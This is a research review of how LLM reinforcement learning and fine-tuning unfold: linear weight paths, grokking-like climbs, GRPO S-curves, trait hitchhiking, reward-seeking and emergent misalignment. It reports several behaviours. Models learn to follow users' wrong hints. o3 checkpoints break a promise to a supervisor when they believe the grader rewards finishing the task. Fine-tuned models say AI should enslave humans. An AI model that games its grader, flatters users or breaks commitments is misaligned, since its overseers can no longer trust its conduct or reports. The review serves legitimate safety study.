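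### Forecasting later checkpoints

Forecasting is a harder test than fitting, because a line through the early checkpoints cannot anticipate a bend that comes later. Wang and colleagues took the weights at steps $t_0$ and $t_1$ and continued in the same direction to a later step $t'$:

$$W_{t'} = W_{t_0} + \beta\,(W_{t_1} - W_{t_0}), \qquad \beta = \frac{t' - t_0}{t_1 - t_0}$$

When the forecast was based on steps 0 and 300, performance on AIME 2024 improved up to about step 900 and then fell. The early direction was useful for about three times the distance over which the researchers had measured it. They attribute the fall to small errors in the estimated slopes, which a large $\beta$ magnifies, but a real bend in the path would have much the same effect.

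Alternating real training with extrapolation worked better. With 20 real steps for every 100 extrapolated ones, the model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, whereas ordinary training needed 1,100. The speedup fell to 1.6 times at a target of 40%, which took 900 real steps on a schedule that alternated 100 real steps with 100 extrapolated ones. Early training seems to reveal most of the direction, but the last few percentage points require more real training.

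Extrapolating the model's outputs instead of its weights gave better results than real training, with an average score of 46.7 against 44.8 over four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extrapolation keeps the steady early trend and avoids the damage that long runs do late in training.

Wei and colleagues extrapolated along the single direction they had found for each matrix. They observed the first part of a 500-step run and predicted checkpoints up to step 1,000. The table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems:

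| Base model (accuracy before training) | Steps observed | Real run, step 500 | Forecast, step 500 | Forecast, step 750 | Forecast, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (48.2) | 125 | 71.5 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B (64.0) | 75 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 82.7 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B (64.0) | 125 | 85.5 | 83.7 | 73.8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B (73.9) | 50 | 88.5 | 84.7 | 57.4 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B (73.9) | 125 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 85.6 |

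The forecasts for step 500 are impressive, but there was less left to predict than one might think. In the 1.5B run, a forecast just 25 steps beyond a 75-step window scored 67.8, which captures about five-sixths of the whole gain. Accuracy is also a lenient test of a forecast, since the real weights could differ from the predicted ones and still get the same score.

Some of the forecasts fail beyond step 500. Observing the 4B model for longer made its long-range forecasts worse. If the run followed one fixed line with some noise around it, more observations should have improved them. The dominant direction probably turns during training, by an amount that differs between models.

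In *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared linear forecasts with the actual weights. They fitted lines to the rank-1 components of the first ten checkpoints, which covered 100 steps, and used them to predict the next five. For more than half of the parameter updates, the R² was below zero, meaning the line predicted worse than a constant would have.

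This is the most direct evidence against the view, but it conflicts less with Wei and colleagues' result than it seems. Chen and colleagues recomputed the rank-1 component at each checkpoint, so it could rotate, whereas Wei and colleagues held one direction fixed. Any trend across five neighbouring checkpoints is also small relative to the noise. When Chen and colleagues replaced the straight lines with a learned, curved forecast, a 7B model averaged 24.2 on five mathematics benchmarks after 250 real steps, compared with 22.7 for the better of two linear methods. Wei and colleagues also tried a neural network but found no consistent benefit. The path is probably close to straight over a whole run, but curved enough to spoil a forecast that is long or needs to be very precise.

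### Why noisy rewards might straighten the path

A transformer is highly nonlinear, so straight paths need an explanation. Wang and colleagues first tested three simple ones. The learning rate in RLVR is very low, which might keep the weights in a region where the model looks linear. But the paths stayed straight when the learning rate was raised tenfold, even though training became unstable and AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 42% to 32%. The optimizer, AdamW, averages recent gradients and could smooth the path, but plain gradient descent gave similar results. Earlier SFT could also have been responsible, but a run without it gave similar results too.

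Their explanation is that the training signal is noisy. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, whatever it contributed, so training penalises sound steps in failed solutions and may reward mistakes that the model later corrects. Over many updates these errors largely cancel, leaving what successful answers most often have in common. Individual gradients do look noisy, since their correlation with the main direction of the run is below 0.03.

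They also prove a theorem about a simplified version of GRPO. Let $p$ be the current success rate and $v_R$ the average gradient, at the starting weights, of the log-probability of successful answers. Near the start, the expected gradient is approximately

$$g \approx \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\; v_R.$$

The starting model determines $v_R$, so this makes precise the idea that the direction is set early. The factor in front grows from 0.5 to 2 as the success rate rises from 20% to 80%, so under plain gradient descent the speed could quadruple without any change of direction.

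The theorem assumes the lazy regime, in which the model stays close to its linear approximation. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives this assumption some support, since it found that linear approximations closely matched models trained with reinforcement learning. The theorem explains straight paths by this closeness rather than by noise, so it doesn't need the rewards to be noisy.

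The noise explanation therefore rests mainly on an experiment. Removing the noise from RLVR would have taken too much computation, so Wang and colleagues added noise to SFT. They reversed the sign of the loss for randomly chosen tokens, which pushes the model away from the example it is supposed to imitate. The median R² of the weights rose from 0.426 to 0.582, and to 0.568 with a version that acts on whole sequences. The median fell again when they added still more noise.

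Noise seems to straighten the path, but it closes only a little over a third of the gap between SFT and the main reinforcement learning run. Reversing signs also slows learning, so the noisy runs may look straighter only because they covered less of a curved path. The gap is also hard to interpret because the SFT run used a different model, different data and a learning rate 1,000 times higher than the main run's.

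### Starting points and recipe steps

At least nine of the 12 reinforcement learning runs started from models that had already learned to imitate long reasoning traces. Any abrupt change might have happened during that earlier training, with RLVR only refining the result. But the run from the Qwen3-8B base model had the highest median R² of all, which removes most of this objection. Wei and colleagues also started from base models in all three of their runs.

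A weaker form of the objection still holds. Developers now include worked-out reasoning in base model training, as with Olmo 3, and Wei and colleagues' 8B model solved 73.9% of the MATH problems before reinforcement learning began. None of these runs shows what happens when a model starts with almost no ability at the task.

If the starting model sets the direction of post-training, separate runs from it should improve on the same problems. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tested this with many existing runs from two base models. Gains on individual problems were correlated between checkpoints from different families of runs, with a median correlation of 0.50 for one base model and 0.33 for the other. The best-matched pairs reached 0.74 and 0.68. A single existing checkpoint also predicted the gains of a new run better than any signal from the base model alone. The starting model clearly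 matters, but correlations of this size leave room for substantial effects from the data, the algorithm and chance.

The view fits the evidence much less well outside reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues applied their rank-1 test to other kinds of post-training, including distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs. Distillation is "offline" if the stronger model wrote the training text and "online" if the model being trained wrote it.

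| Training | Average size of the update | Share of final MATH-500 accuracy kept by rank-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline distillation | 21.24 | 1.5% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 2.5% |
| Online distillation | 1.46 | 56.4% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 62.25% |
| RLVR (DAPO, a variant of GRPO) | 0.01 | 100% |

One direction can reproduce more of the result when the update is smaller. These runs differ in their data and sometimes in their base model, so the ranking may not be entirely due to the training method. Still, a pipeline that begins with SFT is unlikely to follow one straight line from the base model to the finished assistant. A low R² doesn't mean that SFT has stages, because it is as compatible with a smooth curve as with a series of jumps.

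### Sudden behaviour on a straight path

Even if the weights move in a straight line, behaviour can change suddenly, as in the earlier example of refusal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar point about grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it suddenly generalizes to new ones. This jump can be a delayed effect of slow internal change. In networks that learn modular addition, researchers can track the parts of the eventual circuit before accuracy jumps.

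A sudden jump in scores is weak evidence against the smooth-drift view if steady growth can explain it more simply. Such jumps still matter for monitoring, because someone who watches only scores would miss the slow change visible in log-probabilities.

A more serious limitation of the token measurements is that Wang and colleagues took them only on answers written by the starting model. They show how the log-probabilities of those answers change during training, but they would miss a strategy that the starting model never used. The log-probabilities could therefore follow straight lines even if the model developed new behaviour in other answers.

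Wang and colleagues also found one point where the weights stop moving linearly, near entropy collapse, when the model's next-token probabilities become so concentrated that it rarely explores other answers. They don't know which comes first, but if the loss of linearity does, it could serve as an early warning of the collapse. They also expect that changing the mix of problems during a run would produce a path of straight segments that bends where the data changes, though they haven't tested this.

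The most informative test of this view would be to measure how straight the weights' path is during a run in which reward rises abruptly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports such runs, in which models have almost no success for a long time before their performance surges. No study yet seems to have made this measurement.

The closest case is an experiment by Cai and colleagues, who trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play Kuhn poker, a very simple card game, against itself. Its win rate against a Gemini model rose from 3% after a twentieth of the training to 43% after two-fifths, and ended at 65%, which is a steep rise but not an abrupt one. Extrapolating from the first twentieth, when the improvement had barely begun, gave a final win rate of only 4%, and extrapolating from the first tenth gave 12%. Extrapolating from the first two-fifths, when most of the rise had already happened, gave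 59%.

The theorem gives a reason to expect the same in runs with abrupt rises. Its direction $v_R$ is an average over successful answers. If the starting model never solves a task, there is no such average, so the reward cannot set a direction until the first success.

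## The view that reinforcement learning has abrupt transitions of its own

When the starting model never solves a task, reinforcement learning can make almost no progress for hundreds of steps and then succeed suddenly. The best-documented cases come from DELTA, a collection of programming problems that Yiyou Sun and colleagues built for *RL Grokking Recipe*. They wanted to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model a procedure it could not carry out before, so some of the problems had to be unlike anything in the pretraining data.

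### A sudden climb from almost zero

These problems are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a string of coloured tape. A factory can remove the colour at the front of the string, add a colour at the end and route the robot according to what it finds. Sun and colleagues replaced the game's diagrams with a small programming language and wrote new puzzles. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

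Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model that had already been through post-training, solved none of the HAS puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Training it with GRPO on a strict reward, which is 1 if the program passes every test case and 0 otherwise, also got nowhere, because a group of answers that all fail produces no gradient. A different sequence of rewards worked:

1. The researchers first rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. This partial credit stopped improving after about 100 steps, when fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test.
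2. They then switched to the strict reward. For about 450 steps, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1%.
3. The share then climbed suddenly, and the trained model ended up solving all of the test puzzles.

The researchers call the climb grokking, but it resembles grokking mainly in shape, because the model failed even on its training problems until the climb began.

Sun and colleagues saw this pattern again when they trained the same model on REGEX, another Manufactoria problem family, though its success rate collapsed later in training. They also saw it when they trained Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different model family, on HAS. The pattern also appeared on a more familiar kind of task, writing programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving containers. Qwen3-4B-Instruct could already solve a few of these problems, so they used the strict reward from the start,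 and success on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200.

Partial credit doesn't always help. On PREPEND, a harder family, the model's partial-credit score rose slightly and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only with the right kind of puzzle. REGEX, which like HAS involves finding patterns in the tape, prepared the model for HAS, while COMPR, which is about as hard as REGEX but treats the tape as a binary number, did not.

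The HAS climb passes the schedule test because it came about 450 steps after the change of reward, and the problems, reward and learning rate stayed the same throughout the plateau and the climb. The Nemotron-14B result helps with the order test because that model was pretrained separately, but a plateau followed by a climb is a very short sequence to compare. Sun and colleagues report scores but no measurements of the model's internals, so nobody can yet apply the joint-change test. The case for a real transition is weakest on the simpler-account test.

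### The S-curve built into GRPO

GRPO can produce a long plateau and a sudden climb just by making one existing behaviour more likely. Suppose a model succeeds whenever it shows a certain behaviour and fails otherwise. Let $p$ be the probability of the behaviour and $z$ its log-odds. In a very large group of answers, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure an advantage of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Rewarding successes raises $z$, and so does penalising failures. The average of the two effects, in suitable units of time, is

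$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \big[p(1-p)\big]^{3/2}, \qquad t(p) = 2\left[\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} - \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\,\right].$$

$t(p)$ is the time at which the success rate reaches $p$, measured from the moment it passes 50%. Starting from a success rate of 0.01%, the model takes about 195 units of time to reach 10% and only 11 more to reach 90%, although no new mechanism forms at any point.

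The table compares this rule with two others. Under the first, the log-odds rise at a constant rate, as in the earlier example of refusal. The second, in the last column, leaves out the division by the standard deviation, as Olmo 3 does, which changes the exponent in the equation for $p$ from 3/2 to 2. Times are comparable only within a column.

| Part of the run | Constant rise in log-odds | GRPO | GRPO without the division |
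|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 2.4 | 14 | 95 |
| From 0.1% to 10% | 4.7 | 58 | about 1,000 |
| From 0.01% to 10% | 7.0 | 195 | about 10,000 |
| From 10% to 90% | 4.4 | 11 | 27 |

The plateaus are so long because the model rarely produces the successful behaviour and so has little to learn from. Also, when the behaviour's probability is very low, even a large change in its log-odds barely affects how often it appears.

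This account fits the timing in DELTA reasonably well. If the strict reward took over at a success rate of 0.01%, the equation predicts 180 units of time to reach 1% and another 25 to reach 90%. If the 180 units correspond to the observed 450 steps, the climb from 1% to 90% takes about 60 steps, which would look abrupt on a plot of the whole run.

The contrast is even greater in practice because real groups are small. Sun and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem. The advantage of a single success among 16 answers is about 3.9, whereas in the equation it is 100 when the success rate is 0.01%, so the expected push at that rate is about 26 times weaker than in the equation. The push also comes in rare bursts, because each training step used 48 problems, or 768 answers, which at that rate would give about one success every 13 steps. The length of the plateau would therefore depend partly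 on luck.

The model's failure in 128 attempts doesn't rule this out. If the researchers tested all 100 held-out puzzles this way, the model failed all 12,800 attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 0.01% would have more than a one in four chance of doing the same. The early training on partial credit may also have raised the success rate before the switch to the strict reward.

One of DELTA's follow-up experiments also suggests that successes were accumulating before the climb. The researchers saved correct answers and added up to three of them to the group when the same problem came up again. The climb came earlier, though the model then converged more slowly. Saved answers can only help if the model has already produced some, so it must have solved some problems during the plateau.

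### What the S-curve leaves out

The equation describes one behaviour, but the 742 training puzzles in HAS need different programs. If each puzzle had its own S-curve, those starting at 0.1% would reach 10% after 58 units and those starting at 0.01% after 195, so the average would rise gradually. The sudden rise in the average therefore suggests that most of the puzzles depend on something shared, such as a general method for searching the tape. That method may still have been present before training, but rarely used.

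*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) has more direct evidence that improvement can spread. Its models played a game in which a key usually works but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. They first learned from a corpus of decisions, which determined how often they tried each tool. When the corpus contained the switch in 1 of 23 decisions, 9 of 10 reinforcement learning runs with small groups learned to switch. When the switch was too rare in the corpus, reinforcement learning strengthened the models' preference for the key.

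In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the game's rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching to the hammer on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. How often the model had tried the hammer at a particular decision barely predicted whether that decision improved, but whether the whole run took off predicted it much better. A separate S-curve for each decision cannot explain this, because training would not push the model towards the hammer at a decision where it never tries it. Part of what the model learned must be shared across decisions.

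DELTA's bouncing-ball results support the same conclusion. After training on single skills, such as handling a moving container or gravity, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two skills it had never seen together, compared with almost none before training. It still failed on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as constructing perfectly periodic motion. The model learned something reusable, but these tests came after the climb, so they don't show when that learning happened.

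Several experiments could separate a real transition from an S-curve. The most direct would take programs that the finished model writes and measure how likely each earlier checkpoint was to write them. If the simpler account is right, the log-odds of these programs should rise throughout the plateau, and the rise should speed up, because the equation predicts that log-odds rise 50 times faster at a success rate of 50% than at 0.01%. A bend in the log-odds is therefore not enough to show a transition. They would have to rise at a different speed than the equation predicts for the current success rate.

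Researchers could also vary the starting success rate, $p_0$. In the idealized equation, the time spent at very low rates is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p_0}$, so quadrupling $p_0$ should halve the plateau. With small groups, the plateau should shrink to about a quarter of its length. If the plateau were instead the time needed to build a mechanism that takes a fixed amount of training, its length would not follow either rule.

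Comparing the few correct programs from the plateau with those written after the climb may also help. If both use the same method, training probably made an existing method more common. If the early programs rely on special cases and a general method replaces them during the climb, the change would be much closer to a phase transition in the strict sense. The strongest evidence would be a component inside the model that appears over the same few checkpoints as the climb and whose removal takes away the new ability. Olsson and colleagues had that kind of evidence for induction heads in small transformers.

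### Calculation first, planning second

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes something closer to a sequence of stages than DELTA's single jump per run. In this account, a model first becomes reliable at routine work such as arithmetic, substitution and formatting. After that, most of its progress comes from planning, such as trying another approach or going back to check an assumption, though the two phases overlap.

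To measure them, the researchers separated planning from routine work in the models' text. They collected phrases of three to five words from correct solutions and grouped those with similar meanings. They then kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions, assuming that planning phrases recur across many problems. They counted the words in these phrases as planning tokens and everything else as execution tokens.

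For the first phase, they tracked how confident the model was about execution tokens. Perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text low probability, fell sharply on these tokens early in training and then levelled off. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its next-token probabilities, also fell. For the second phase, they measured the variety of planning phrases, using the entropy of how often each one occurred. This rose steadily in the Qwen models, along with accuracy and answer length. In Llama-3.1-8B it began to rise only later. The variety of routine steps that followed a given planning phrase stayed about the same.

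The findings come from eight language and vision-language models, but the first phase was short or missing in some of the stronger ones, including Qwen3-4B-Instruct. This makes sense if those models were already reliable at routine work, but it means the sequence depends on the starting point. The measurements also come only from the models' outputs. The growing variety of planning phrases could partly be a side effect of longer answers, since this kind of entropy estimate tends to rise with the amount of text. The researchers found the same trends after randomly removing 30% of the phrases from their list, which eases concern about the exact choice of phrases but doesn't address the effect of answer length.

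Even if the order is real, the GRPO equation could produce it. Under that equation, a skill that the model already uses successfully 30% of the time reaches 90% after 7 units, while one that starts at 0.1% takes 68 units. The common skill therefore improves before the rare one, although both follow the same smooth rule. Because the starting model fixes how common each skill is, the order would also recur across seeds, so the order test cannot rule out this explanation.

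Wang, Xu and colleagues modified GRPO to give planning tokens a larger share of the learning signal, and the modified version did better than their strong baselines. This is some evidence that planning limits progress, but it doesn't show that planning starts to matter at a particular point in training. Increasing the signal on planning tokens only early in a run, or only late, would test that.

They also use the two phases to explain the "aha moments" that DeepSeek's researchers had described in R1, in which a model seems to acquire a new skill suddenly. On this explanation, the model has discovered a powerful strategy, such as stopping to reconsider. But the same paper describes reinforcement learning as rediscovering strategies that the model had inherited from human-written solutions in its pretraining data. If so, an ability that looks new may be an inherited habit that has become common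 enough to notice.

The word "wait" is a good example, because models often use it when they stop to reconsider. In the GRPO run described earlier, whose weights moved along nearly straight lines, "wait" became steadily more likely. Someone reading only a few answers from each checkpoint could still miss the word for a long time and then see it often. But that model had already learned to imitate R1's reasoning, so the run isn't evidence of how the word first became common in R1.

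### Traits that the reward does not target

The behaviour discussed so far is what the reward was meant to encourage, but safety researchers are often more concerned with behaviour that spreads as a side effect. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait's average value changes from one generation to the next.

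Let $s$ be the amount of a trait in an answer, for instance 1 if the answer agrees with a user's suggestion and 0 otherwise, and let $T$ be its average over all the answers a model might give. A training step multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor $\omega$. If the trait depends only on the text of the answer, its average changes by

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

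A trait spreads if answers with it gain more probability, on average, than answers without it, even if the trait itself doesn't raise the reward. Soubki and colleagues call a trait that spreads without raising the reward a hitchhiker. They compare it to the male widowbird's very long tail, which attracts mates without making the bird better at defending its territory.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested one of the four answers. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers measured how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint pointed to it than when the hint pointed to a different wrong answer. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint in this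 test. Following hints that are right at least half the time is a good strategy for a model that is bad at arithmetic, since random guessing is right only a quarter of the time.

The Price equation closely matched the measured changes, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the equation is true by definition. The match shows that the researchers could estimate the equation's terms from samples, not that they could have predicted the spread of the trait in advance, since calculating $\omega$ requires the checkpoint after the update as well as the one before.

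The equation still extends the argument about S-curves to side effects. For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance is $T(1-T)$ times the difference in average $\omega$ between answers with the trait and answers without it. For the same difference, a trait present in half the answers changes 2,500 times faster than one present in 0.01% of them. An unwanted trait can therefore stay almost invisible for most of a run and then spread quickly, even if the difference in average $\omega$ stays the same. If no answer shows the trait, selection cannot increase it.

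Traits can also be internal, such as the strength of a feature in the model's activations. For these traits, the full equation has a second term, because training can change the internal state that goes with an answer as well as the answer's probability. This term would matter most for finding stages, since it could reflect internal reorganisation. Soubki and colleagues removed it by training only the layers after the one they measured, so their experiment cannot show whether such reorganisation happens in ordinary training.

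### Reward-seeking during the training of o3

Reward-seeking is a side effect that developers particularly want to catch. A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it believes will earn reward from its grader, which scores its answers. This is hard to detect in ordinary tests because a model that follows its developers' intentions behaves the same way as long as the grader rewards what they intend.

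Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader prefers some feature $f$ while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then took how often $f$ appeared in the first copy's output and subtracted how often it appeared in the second's. The shorter account on OpenAI's blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), calls this difference the grader gap. A positive gap means that the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the other authority's.

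The researchers applied this to several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. On three harmless features of coding style, averaged over 14 evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints. When the documents put two other authorities in conflict, the gap changed comparatively little. More thorough absorption of the documents or greater obedience to everyone therefore does not fully explain the growing gap in the grader's favour.

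A second test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference also grew in log-odds, from about 0.7 to 4.2, so the growth isn't just an effect of measuring in percentages. By the late checkpoint, the model's honesty in this test depended largely on what it inferred about the grader's preferences.

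These results are good evidence that reward-seeking increased, but not that it increased in steps. The honesty test covers only two checkpoints, which cannot distinguish a gradual rise from a jump. The coding tests cover more checkpoints and show an upward trend, but averaging over 14 evaluations would smooth out jumps that came at different times. Højmark and colleagues also note that the strength of the trend varies by evaluation. To look for steps, researchers would need closely spaced checkpoints and a separate curve for each evaluation, preferably in log-odds.

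The effect may also be specific to some training runs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. This is evidence against reward-seeking being a stage that every model reaches once reinforcement learning begins. It doesn't undermine the result for o3, because the two models differ in many ways, including their data and how much reinforcement learning they received.

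### Why a general strategy might take over

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. One such argument is the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The hypothesis rests on a mathematical toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. In the model, the boundary between the cases where reward-seeking dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when both the starting probability and the diversity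 are on logarithmic scales.

A small calculation with GRPO shows how such a boundary can arise. Suppose training covers $N$ environments equally. In each one the model can succeed either by a trick that works only there, with probability $s$, or by a general strategy that works everywhere, with probability $q$. Every success with the general strategy strengthens it in all $N$ environments, while each trick is strengthened only in its own. If each strategy has its own adjustable score in the model, the ratio of $q$ to $s$ changes according to

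$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{s} = \left(q - \frac{s}{N}\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad p = q + s.$$

The general strategy gains on the tricks if $q$ is greater than $s/N$ and falls behind if $q$ is smaller. With 100 environments, it can start 50 times rarer than the tricks and overtake them if training continues long enough, but if it starts 200 times rarer, it falls further behind. On logarithmic scales, the boundary $q = s/N$ is a straight line.

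Unlike the abruptness of an S-curve, this kind appears between runs. Each run can change smoothly, but a small difference in the starting model or the mix of environments can decide which strategy comes to dominate. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes related "rich-get-richer" dynamics, and concentrates on what pretraining, mid-training and early SFT pass on to reinforcement learning. The calculation assumes that the strategies don't otherwise affect each other, which is unlikely in a language model. A direct test would apply the same reinforcement learning to a series of models in which reward-seeking is progressively more common. If there is a threshold, the finished models should fall into two groups, even though the starting models differ only by degrees.

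## Sudden onsets of broad misalignment during fine-tuning

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow fault makes it misbehave broadly. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained insecure code. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that users had explicitly asked for. Training on bad medical advice or risky financial advice also causes broad misalignment.

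Broad misalignment is relevant to whether post-training has stages because several groups have reported that it appears suddenly during fine-tuning, and one group reported that the weights change direction at the same time.

### A sharp turn in a small adapter

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known transition of this kind in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it. At rank 1, the lowest possible, the corrected matrix is

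$$W' = W + \alpha\, b\, a^{\top},$$

where $a$ picks out one direction in the matrix's input, $b$ is the direction it adds to the output, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. One such adapter on a single matrix was enough to make a model broadly misaligned. Over a narrow window of training steps, the path of the adapter's vectors turned sharply, and the size of the gradient peaked.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, explain how to measure such a turn. At each step $t$, one compares the movement over the next five steps with the movement over the last five:

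$$c_t = \cos\big(b_{t+5} - b_t,\; b_{t-5} - b_t\big)$$

On a straight path, the two differences point in opposite directions and $c_t$ is −1. If the path doubles back on itself, $c_t$ is +1.

The matching change in behaviour was clearest when each checkpoint was tested with its adapter scaled up by a constant factor. Misaligned answers then appeared abruptly over the same window. But scaling can itself make a change look sudden. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer are −8 plus the strength of the adapter, which grows at a constant rate. Multiplying the adapter by 5 then makes the S-curve in the probability of misaligned answers five times narrower and moves it earlier in the run. The more important test is whether scaling can misalign checkpoints from before the turn at all.

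The turn may also come partly from the form of the adapter. Training normally starts with $b$ at zero and $a$ random. Suppose the loss pulls the weight matrix in a direction $M$ that never changes, and write $M$ as a sum of pieces $\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$, as in the singular value decomposition above. Under gradient descent with very small steps, and with the scale $\alpha$ set to 1,

$$\frac{db}{dt} = M a, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = M^{\top} b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u_i \cdot b(t) = \big(v_i \cdot a(0)\big)\,\sinh(\sigma_i t).$$

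At first the random $a$ largely determines where $b$ points, but the strongest piece of $M$ grows fastest and eventually determines the direction. If one piece is twice as strong as another and $a$ starts with 100 times more of the weaker one, $b$ stays within 10° of the weaker direction for the first 45% of the time it takes to come within 10° of the stronger one. The adapter therefore turns even though the training signal is constant. This turn is less abrupt than the one Turner and colleagues reported, so it probably does not fully explain that one. It would also happen on harmless data, but not under full fine-tuning, which updates every weight directly.

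Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce the turn in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. With a rank-1 adapter, $c_t$ spiked near step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases. One would expect this from the adapter's form, since $b$ starts from zero only once. The gradient norm also spiked near step 200 in a run with rank-32 adapters throughout the model, but Rao and colleagues regard that spike as spurious.

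They conclude that the turn does not coincide with misalignment, but they compare the turn in the rank-1 run with misalignment scores from the rank-32 run, which weakens the conclusion. Still, $c_t$ kept oscillating in every phase, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, so on this evidence a turn in the adapter is a poor marker of misalignment.

### Most of the change in the answers is something else

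Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in Emergent Misalignment*, looked for transitions in the model's answers instead of its weights. They measured how much the distribution of answers changes from one part of the fine-tuning run to the next. A peak in this measure marks a rapid change of any kind in the answers.

The study used order parameters to find out what changes. In physics, an order parameter is a quantity that differs between two phases, such as the magnetisation of a piece of iron. Here, each order parameter is a property described in plain English, such as how aligned or wordy an answer is, and another language model scores the answers on it. A score keeps only part of the information in an answer, so the distribution of scores can't change more than the distribution of answers. Dividing the change in scores by the change in answers gives the share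 of the transition that the order parameter captures.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that alignment made up only about 3% of the total shift in Arnold and Lörch's decomposition, and that it worsened last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. Arnold and Lörch also found that the transition in behaviour came after the gradient norm peaked. Someone who took that peak for the onset of misalignment would date it too early and would mostly be looking at other changes. The lag doesn't rule out a stage, since the induction circuit also began to form before behaviour showed it. But a gradient peak followed by a change in behaviour does not pass the joint-change test without evidence that one leads to the other.

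The measured onset also depends on how researchers score the answers. The usual metric counts a coherent answer as misaligned if a judge model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 15 and their average falls steadily from 90 to 30. Halfway through the fall, only about 2% of answers count as misaligned, and at the end half do. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that measured rates are sensitive to the questions, the judge and the threshold, and may reflect a loss of capability rather than misalignment. They also found that models with similar overall rates can differ greatly in which of eight kinds of misaligned behaviour they show, so a single onset may combine several kinds.

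### When misalignment starts relative to the task

Betley and colleagues tracked the onset of misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, testing a checkpoint every 10 steps in runs with five seeds. Models trained on secure and insecure code both changed rapidly at first, and their alignment measures began to diverge after about 40 steps. After that, the log-probability of misaligned choices rose steadily in the models trained on insecure code, while it levelled off or fell in those trained on secure code. The simpler-account test requires this kind of measurement, and the result looks more like a split followed by gradual change than a sudden jump.

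Schreiber and Goldstein covered more models, training 12 open ones, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code with two seeds. Each run had about 40 steps of 128 examples, with a checkpoint about every five steps. For each run they looked for the last safe checkpoint, the latest at which the model trained on insecure code was not significantly less aligned than its secure-code counterpart. The table lists every model that became misaligned in at least one run, with the share of the insecure-code task it had learned by that checkpoint.

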